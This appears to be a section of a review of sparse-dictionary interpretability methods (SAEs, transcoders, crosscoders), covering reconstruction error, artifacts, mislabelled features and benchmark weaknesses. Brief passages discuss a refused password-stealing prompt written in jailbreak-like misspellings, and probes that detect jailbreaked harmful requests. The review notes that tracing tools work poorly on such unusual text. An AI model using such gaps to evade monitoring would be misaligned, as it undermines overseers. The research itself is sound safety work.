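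*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) questions whether a lower reconstruction error means a better substitute. The paper compares transcoders with a much simpler replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. This replacement keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and passes the result through one learned linear map. Transcoders had a much lower reconstruction error, but the simpler replacement preserved the model's predictions better, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The same pattern held in other models.

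Some of what a transcoder learns to rebuild therefore seems to make little difference to the output. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. At practical levels of sparsity, however, attribution graphs built from neurons had lower (worse) replacement scores than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than graphs from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features.

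### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an SAE's error is far from random noise, which would only slightly blur the description of the activation that the active features give. "Dark matter" is their name for the variation in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. Using about 247,000 activations from open models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, they fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the activation. On held-out activations, the map explained about half of the variation in the error (15 to 72 per cent, depending on the SAE). The size of the error was even more predictable, at 70 to 95 per cent. The tokens that a small SAE rebuilt badly were mostly ones that a larger SAE also rebuilt badly.

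Engels and colleagues used the map to split the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with sparsity held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part about the same size. This suggests that the linear part contains features the smaller dictionaries had not learned, while the nonlinear part contains something else.

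To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. They got a stronger result by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best active features, which reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part. If the nonlinear part stays constant at larger scales too, adding features to the same kind of dictionary will never remove it.

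Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced an activation in Gemma 2 9B with its SAE reconstruction, the predictions got worse. Adding back either part alone improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's next-token predictions much more than replacing the activations with random vectors at the same distance from the originals, which led him to call the reconstruction errors pathological.

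Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this finding but argued that random vectors were a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points in directions that matter little to the model. Lee and Heimersheim instead shifted each activation along the difference between two other activations from real text. On average, these shifts changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors are therefore probably not unusually harmful for their size, but their effect is still about as large as one would expect if they contain information that the model uses.

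### Explanations that run through the error

Another way to find out how much the error matters is to build an explanation of a task and then remove the error from it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject-verb agreement. In a sentence that begins "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the next verb has to agree with "girls". Their circuits consist of SAE features and error nodes from the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention layers. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces alone:

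$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*M*) is the full model's performance, measured by how strongly it prefers the correct verb form to the incorrect one. Performance is *m*(*C*) after replacing every node outside the circuit with its average value, and *m*(∅) after replacing all nodes this way.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, but a node count is misleading when the circuit includes error nodes. One error node contains everything the SAE missed at that point, so it can hold far more than one feature. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those from the MLPs and attention layers did much less harm. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different method of finding circuits. A likely reason is that the residual stream accumulates the output of all earlier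 layers, so an error there can have a wider effect than an error in one layer's contribution. The features mattered too. When Marks and colleagues left all the error nodes in place, ablating a few feature nodes still eliminated the model's performance on the task.

Average faithfulness can also make a circuit look better than it is. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up of an AI Safety Camp project, describes a replication on Gemma 2 2B. On prompts where the model hardly preferred either verb form, the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero and the scores became extreme. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

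The error nodes may matter because they contain information the task requires, such as intermediate steps towards features in later layers. Or removing them may produce an activation unlike anything later layers normally receive, so that those layers malfunction. The replication gives some support to the first explanation. When the researchers patched in error nodes from a prompt that called for the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form, which is hard to explain if the error only keeps activations normal. Both explanations could still be partly right. Repeating the experiment separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error would help to tell them apart.

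In some attribution graphs, error nodes cover the step that a researcher wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt, written with misspellings and irregular capitals, that asked for an office macro to find and steal passwords. The model refused. The graph contained refusal-related features at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

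They didn't find this surprising, because the prompt was very different from typical text and the CLT was likely to reconstruct the model's activity poorly. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so the tool may be least informative in some of the cases where a safety researcher most needs an explanation.

### Gaps that a better dictionary would not close

These graphs would be incomplete even if the dictionary had no reconstruction error, because they treat attention patterns as fixed and show only active features.

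Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with attention using a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph attributes this answer mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role. They suspect that attention uses such features to find the right option and copy its letter, but acknowledge that this involves a lot of conjecture.

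The completeness and replacement scores don't measure this omission. Frozen attention counts as an ordinary route between nodes in both, so a graph could score 1.0 on each and still not explain why the model chose "B". Explaining the attention patterns is difficult because the attention from one token to another depends on the activations at both. An explanation in terms of features would have to consider pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

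Features can also matter because they are not active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer about someone it has no information on, part of the explanation is whatever kept the "can't answer" features inactive. A standard attribution graph leaves these features out because they are inactive.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they first have to suspect that it matters, and the dictionary contains tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works well, but choosing the pair requires a guess about what the model distinguishes, which gives up some of the benefit of exploring without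 a hypothesis. As an alternative, they propose ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that a single ablation would switch on.

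## Artifacts: what a decomposition adds or misnames

A low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary contains the right features, because training chooses among possible decompositions by sparsity, and the model may organise its computation differently. An artifact is structure that comes from the dictionary's training method rather than from the model. Features may divide concepts where the model does not, change when the dictionary is retrained, or reflect the input text more than anything the model has learned, and their labels can also be wrong.

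### Concepts cut in the wrong places

In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a format that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three in its place: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting.

Cross-layer transcoders split features too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoders grew. Each narrow feature may still represent something real, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". But to study how the model produces the word in general, a researcher has to group these features into supernodes. Different features are also active on different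 prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for tokens starting with a small "l", which together cover the concept well. They also found a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a general concept but does not activate on some examples of it because a more specific feature activates in its place.

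Their main example is a feature in the third layer of the same model that is active on most tokens starting with "S", but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe can read its first letter from the activation. A different feature that responds to variants of the word "short" supplies the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction to the residual stream as the main feature does when active. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

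The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit directions, and that the model's activation on the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features would reconstruct this activation with strengths of 1 and 1, which adds 2 to the penalized total. One feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it just as exactly with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word.

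Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four known directions, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them all. When the second direction occurred only together with the first, the first feature activated only on inputs that contained the first direction without the second, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the two directions. The other two features were unaffected.

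In real language models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of openly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the result with a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A person who reads only the texts on which such a feature is most active would label it "U.S. cities", because those texts would not reveal the exceptions. If an attribution graph for a prompt about New York contained no "U.S. cities" feature, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the city as American.

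Absorption may be less common in the dictionaries that attribution graphs use. Most of the evidence for absorption comes from SAEs on the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither splitting nor absorption appears by default in the single-layer transcoders they trained, although changes to training could induce them.

### The same model, a different dictionary

If a large enough dictionary contained the model's true features, dictionaries of different sizes should at least be compatible with one another. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (none is missing) and atomic (none divides into smaller ones).

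To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. The reconstruction improved if a feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and got worse if the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, because the addition counted it twice. Most of the features that helped had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE. In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one fell into this group, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

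Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features of a smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

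To find out whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital "E". A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that many features can be divided sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the parts are the analysed model's own units, since the second SAE also has a sparsity constraint and explained only 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and doubt that training larger SAEs will lead to a canonical set of features.

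Dictionaries of the same size also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

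Some SAE features may depend entirely on the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, and on average about 35 per cent of the features in one of them had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that reaches zero. If each SAE were only finding a different sample of a much larger set of real features, training more SAEs should eventually turn up a partner for every feature. This more harmless explanation is still possible, because nine SAEs are too few to settle the question and many of the features that appeared in only one SAE had labels that predicted their activity well.

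Feature overlap depends heavily on the training method. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and the older design with a sparsity penalty, found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose confirm that this older design is more stable than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

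A shared seed can also create false agreement between SAEs. Another group found that features matched well across neighbouring layers in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on a shared seed, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection had started from the same one.

### Features that follow single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same test to transcoders and found that many of the recurring features correspond to single neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the direction that activates it and the direction it writes both closely match those of one neuron in the MLP that the transcoder imitates. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because each has its own meaning.

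One study examined 13 openly available transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Neuron features were rare in early layers. In late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, because they are active much more often than other features. Much of what a transcoder describes in late layers is therefore visible in the neurons themselves.

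Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts support a weaker claim than their statement that only neuron features recur across random seeds. Of the features shared by two transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 78 per cent were neuron features when the dictionaries had 32,000 entries, and about 48 per cent when they had a million. They also acknowledge that a substantial number of other features recur in transcoders with the JumpReLU design. A more robust finding is that larger dictionaries added few stable features. The dictionary grew about thirtyfold, but the number of shared features rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units, counting each sign separately.

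Neuron features also account for most of the match between the transcoder's computation and the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the two respond to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means the responses have the same pattern. In one layer, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05. This test covers only very small changes, so it doesn't show how the other features would behave in an intervention.

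The features in a dictionary can depend heavily on how it was initialised. In TopK transcoders, features that did not match a neuron often stayed close to their random initial directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialised the transcoder with the directions of neurons, the share of features that pointed roughly towards a neuron after training rose from 11 to 92 per cent. The transcoder reached the same loss, and reached it faster. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same training loss but describe the same layer very differently.

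A feature that matches no single neuron is not necessarily an artifact, because the model may spread a concept across many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 76 per cent of cases, while neurons almost never did. To translate the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that each had several meanings, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons to represent the colour more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure how far the original model represents such features.

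They also looked briefly at two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that the transcoders' cross-layer connections may not match the original model's computation. If so, some of the short paths that make CLT graphs easy to read would be artifacts.

### A test with known answers

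None of these comparisons can show directly whether a dictionary is correct, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing artificial activations from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with the same number of features and about 20 active at a time, and counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

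In the simpler version, all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the activations contained enough information to find the true features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3. Yet these three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter rule. TopK allows the same number of active features for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, which leaves more room for alternative solutions.

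In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK now recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If this holds for language models, a dictionary would be least reliable for rare concepts, which people are also least likely to have thought of in advance.

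The artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features. This advantage may not extend to real models, because in tests on Gemma 2 2B, the gap between dictionaries with partly random components and fully trained ones was about the same for TopK as for other designs.

### Dictionaries with random parts

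Those tests on real models had a different purpose. Researchers often cite high scores on standard benchmarks as evidence that an SAE has found a model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would score if they prevented part of it from learning. They trained three such baselines on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- In the frozen-decoder baseline, the directions that the features write stay at their random initial values, and only the encoder learns.
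- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the input directions that determine when each feature is active stay random, and the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen baseline, the encoder learns freely, and each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

The comparison between the baselines and fully trained SAEs used four measures. The first was explained variance. The second was interpretability, measured by scoring the automatic labels of 200 features. The third was sparse probing, which tested how well a single feature could classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language. The fourth was causal editing, measured with the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether changing some features changes one fact and leaves others intact. For example, a successful edit might change the model's answer for Paris's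 country to Japan while its answer for the city's language stays French.

The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the best baseline was not the same for every metric. The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

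| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and the soft-frozen baseline, which matches it on causal editing, can still learn a lot. Its features must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions, which lets them turn by up to about 37 degrees. A feature can therefore combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the new direction. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen feature is extremely unlikely to reach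 a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but 0.6 may be enough for many of these tests.

They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a new direction. Explained variance fell to 0.69, sparse probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. The first drop is large, but the other two are modest, so freedom to turn can't be the whole explanation. The size of the dictionary may also contribute, because among more than 70,000 random directions, some will line up with a given concept by chance. The causal editing test also trains a mask that selects which features to change, and a good selection can partly make up for poor features.

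Trained SAEs still did better overall. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues ran, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the nonsignificant differences are weak evidence that the methods are equal. In the other two layers the paper tested, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The test can hardly separate good dictionaries from bad ones when scores are this close to 0.5.

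The study is therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude. Chanin's audit of a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports this reading. Two of the measures failed several checks, and others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. A high score on such measures is poor evidence that an SAE's features belong to the model. The same applies to transcoders if their benchmarks share these weaknesses, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders.

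### Structure from the text or from the loss

An even stricter control is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this using Pythia models of many sizes with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had automatic interpretability scores and reconstruction measures similar to those of SAEs from the trained models.

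A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE trained on those activations can find features for particular words or topics in the text, even though the network does nothing useful with them. According to a comment in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted this result but thought that the automatic labelling method partly explained it. Under either explanation, an interpretable feature is not by itself evidence of anything the model has learned. Finding the same feature across seeds is not enough either, since two SAEs can agree on a feature because both saw the same text.

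Artifacts can also lead to false conclusions about what a model has learned. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature has one activation shared by both models but a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction in the base model has length zero, the feature appears to represent a concept that the model acquired in chat training. A researcher checking what that training changed would look for such features.

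Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated earlier experiments of this kind and found that most of the apparently chat-only features were not specific to the chat model. They identified two causes, both due to the sparsity penalty. In complete shrinkage, the concept is useful in the base model too, but the penalty pushes its direction there to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept in the base model through other features. They sometimes found a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that pointed in exactly the same direction.

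They detected both problems by checking whether the supposedly missing concept was present in the base model's reconstruction error or in what the other features had reconstructed. When they replaced the sparsity penalty with the BatchTopK rule, most of the remaining chat-only features passed these checks. This shows that researchers can find and reduce an artifact once they know how it arises. But the best design for one problem may not be the best for another. BatchTopK performed poorly in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, while TopK did best there but was less stable across seeds. The sparsity penalty was the most stable but produced the false chat-only features.

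### Wrong names for real features

A feature can reflect the model accurately and still have a misleading label. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in addition, one of the few areas where they could check their labels completely. They were studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" and had labelled each feature by reading texts on which it was active. They took one feature to represent a sum that ends in 5, but a plot of its activity on all two-digit addition problems showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They had mislabelled it because, in the texts, the answer that followed such a problem always ended in 5.

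The two labels describe different steps in the computation. A true "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active for 37 + 58. The feature they had found works more like one entry in an addition table, and later features combine several such entries into a sum. Ameisen and colleagues show that some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. A neuron or transcoder feature adds up its inputs before it applies its threshold. If *g*(*x*, *y*) is this total for the problem *x* + *y*, it has one part that depends on *x* and one that depends on *y*, so

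$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If it reads the two numbers directly, each number contributes separately to its input, so its inputs on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter two inputs must then be positive, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature that reads the two numbers directly can represent their sum in general.

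Labels for language are harder to check, because nobody can list every relevant text as they can list addition problems. Ameisen and colleagues consider most of their labels much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active, and expect the problem to be worse for the dozens of slightly different features related to refusals. One feature in their "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on text about Jordan. A label such as "reasoning" could likewise belong to a feature that responds only to certain words. In Paulo and Belrose's study, labels scored 0.72 on average at predicting whether a feature would be active on a text, where guessing would score 0.5.

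An intervention on a single prompt may not reveal that a feature is mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that represents the pair of final digits 6 and 9. Suppressing it on 36 + 59 spread the model's answers over a range of nearby numbers, which one would also expect if the feature represented the sum. A problem such as 37 + 58 distinguishes the two labels because it has the same sum but different final digits, so a feature for the sum would be active and this one would not.

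## Discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Despite these faults, researchers keep reporting useful results from sparse dictionaries, but much simpler methods sometimes do better. Peng and colleagues argue that the results depend on the kind of task. In some tasks, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it in a text ("Does this text mention dogs?") or make a model express it. In others, the researcher has a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wants to find a concept that answers it. They argue that SAEs do poorly when the concept is already known and well when it has to be discovered.

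In this argument, a concept is unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that headlines about surprise attract more clicks.

### Detecting a named concept and steering towards it

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and trained classifiers on its activations at the last token. For the SAE classifiers, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. As baselines, they applied logistic regression and four other standard methods directly to the activations.

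To imitate a practitioner choosing among available methods, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and measured it on test data, once with SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without. With ample, balanced data, an SAE classifier was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE classifiers were excluded.

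The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where using a few meaningful features might reduce overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels, but SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. SAEs also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature is not active on the French phrase.

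Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering with sets of 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept. For steering, a language model rated whether each response included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The table shows averages over both models and the layers tested.

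| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection, since using 144 labelled texts to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels. But the feature chosen this way detected concepts only about as well as counting words, and it did not steer any better.

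In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task closer to a practical safety problem, recognising harmful requests to a chat model even when the user had added a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's safeguards. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. These and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

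Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures. The reconstruction contains less information about a text than the original activation, so a classifier gains no information by using the SAE. Prompting works well for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Supervised methods also have a practical advantage, because someone who can name a concept can usually collect labelled examples of it and use them to target the concept directly.

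Later steering results are somewhat better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, give their posts. They matched features to the tags that the features' activity predicted best, kept the 50 best-matching pairs and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. For several forums, the steering scores came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but remained below prompting. This is good evidence that SAE features can steer well when their labels are right. It is weaker evidence about acting on a known concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature. The dictionary may have no such feature for the concept someone needs to steer towards.

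### Generating hypotheses about texts

The most detailed evidence for the other half of the argument comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from a collection of texts that each come with a value of some target variable, such as the star rating of a restaurant review. It returns short descriptions of texts, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", that predict the target. It has three steps:

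1. An existing model turns each whole text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train a small SAE on these vectors. The dictionaries had between 32 and 4,096 features.
2. A regression predicts the target from the features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains.
3. A language model writes three descriptions of each selected feature, each from ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active. The researchers keep the description that best predicts the feature's activity on 200 texts.

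The second step selects features, but the result is a list of descriptions, which might not inherit the features' predictive power. Movva and colleagues prove a "triangle inequality" that limits the loss. Let *Z* be 1 if the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let *Ẑ* be 1 if the description is true of the text, and let *Y* be the target, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation score of the feature is the difference in the average target between texts with and without it:

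$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

The separation score of the description, *S*(*Ẑ*), has the same form. The proposition states that

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description.

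The proof compares the texts that activate the feature with the texts that fit the description. The average target *Y* can differ between these two groups only because of texts that are in just one of them. Since *Y* lies between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than the larger of 1 − precision and 1 − recall. The same mismatched texts also shift the averages of the texts outside each group, but by less if most texts lack the concept. The denominator accounts for this second shift and is close to 1 for rare concepts.

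The inequality explains why the method should work, but it guarantees little in practice. If precision and recall are both 0.84 and a tenth of the texts contain the concept, the bound is 0.16 / 0.9, or about 0.18. On the headline data described below, 14 of the 15 successful descriptions had separation scores smaller than that. A bound this large can't rule out that a description has lost all of a feature's predictive power, so the descriptions need to be tested directly.

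Movva and colleagues ran this test on three collections:

- pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tried out for the same article, where the target was which one readers clicked more often;
- restaurant reviews from Yelp, where the target was the star rating;
- speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, where the target was the speaker's party.

Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. GPT-4o-mini then marked whether each description was true of each held-out text. A hypothesis counted as significant if it predicted the target in a regression that included the other 19, with a threshold of *p* < 0.0025 to correct for the 20 tests.

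The comparison included three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics by the similarity of their vectors. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and has a language model describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
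| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

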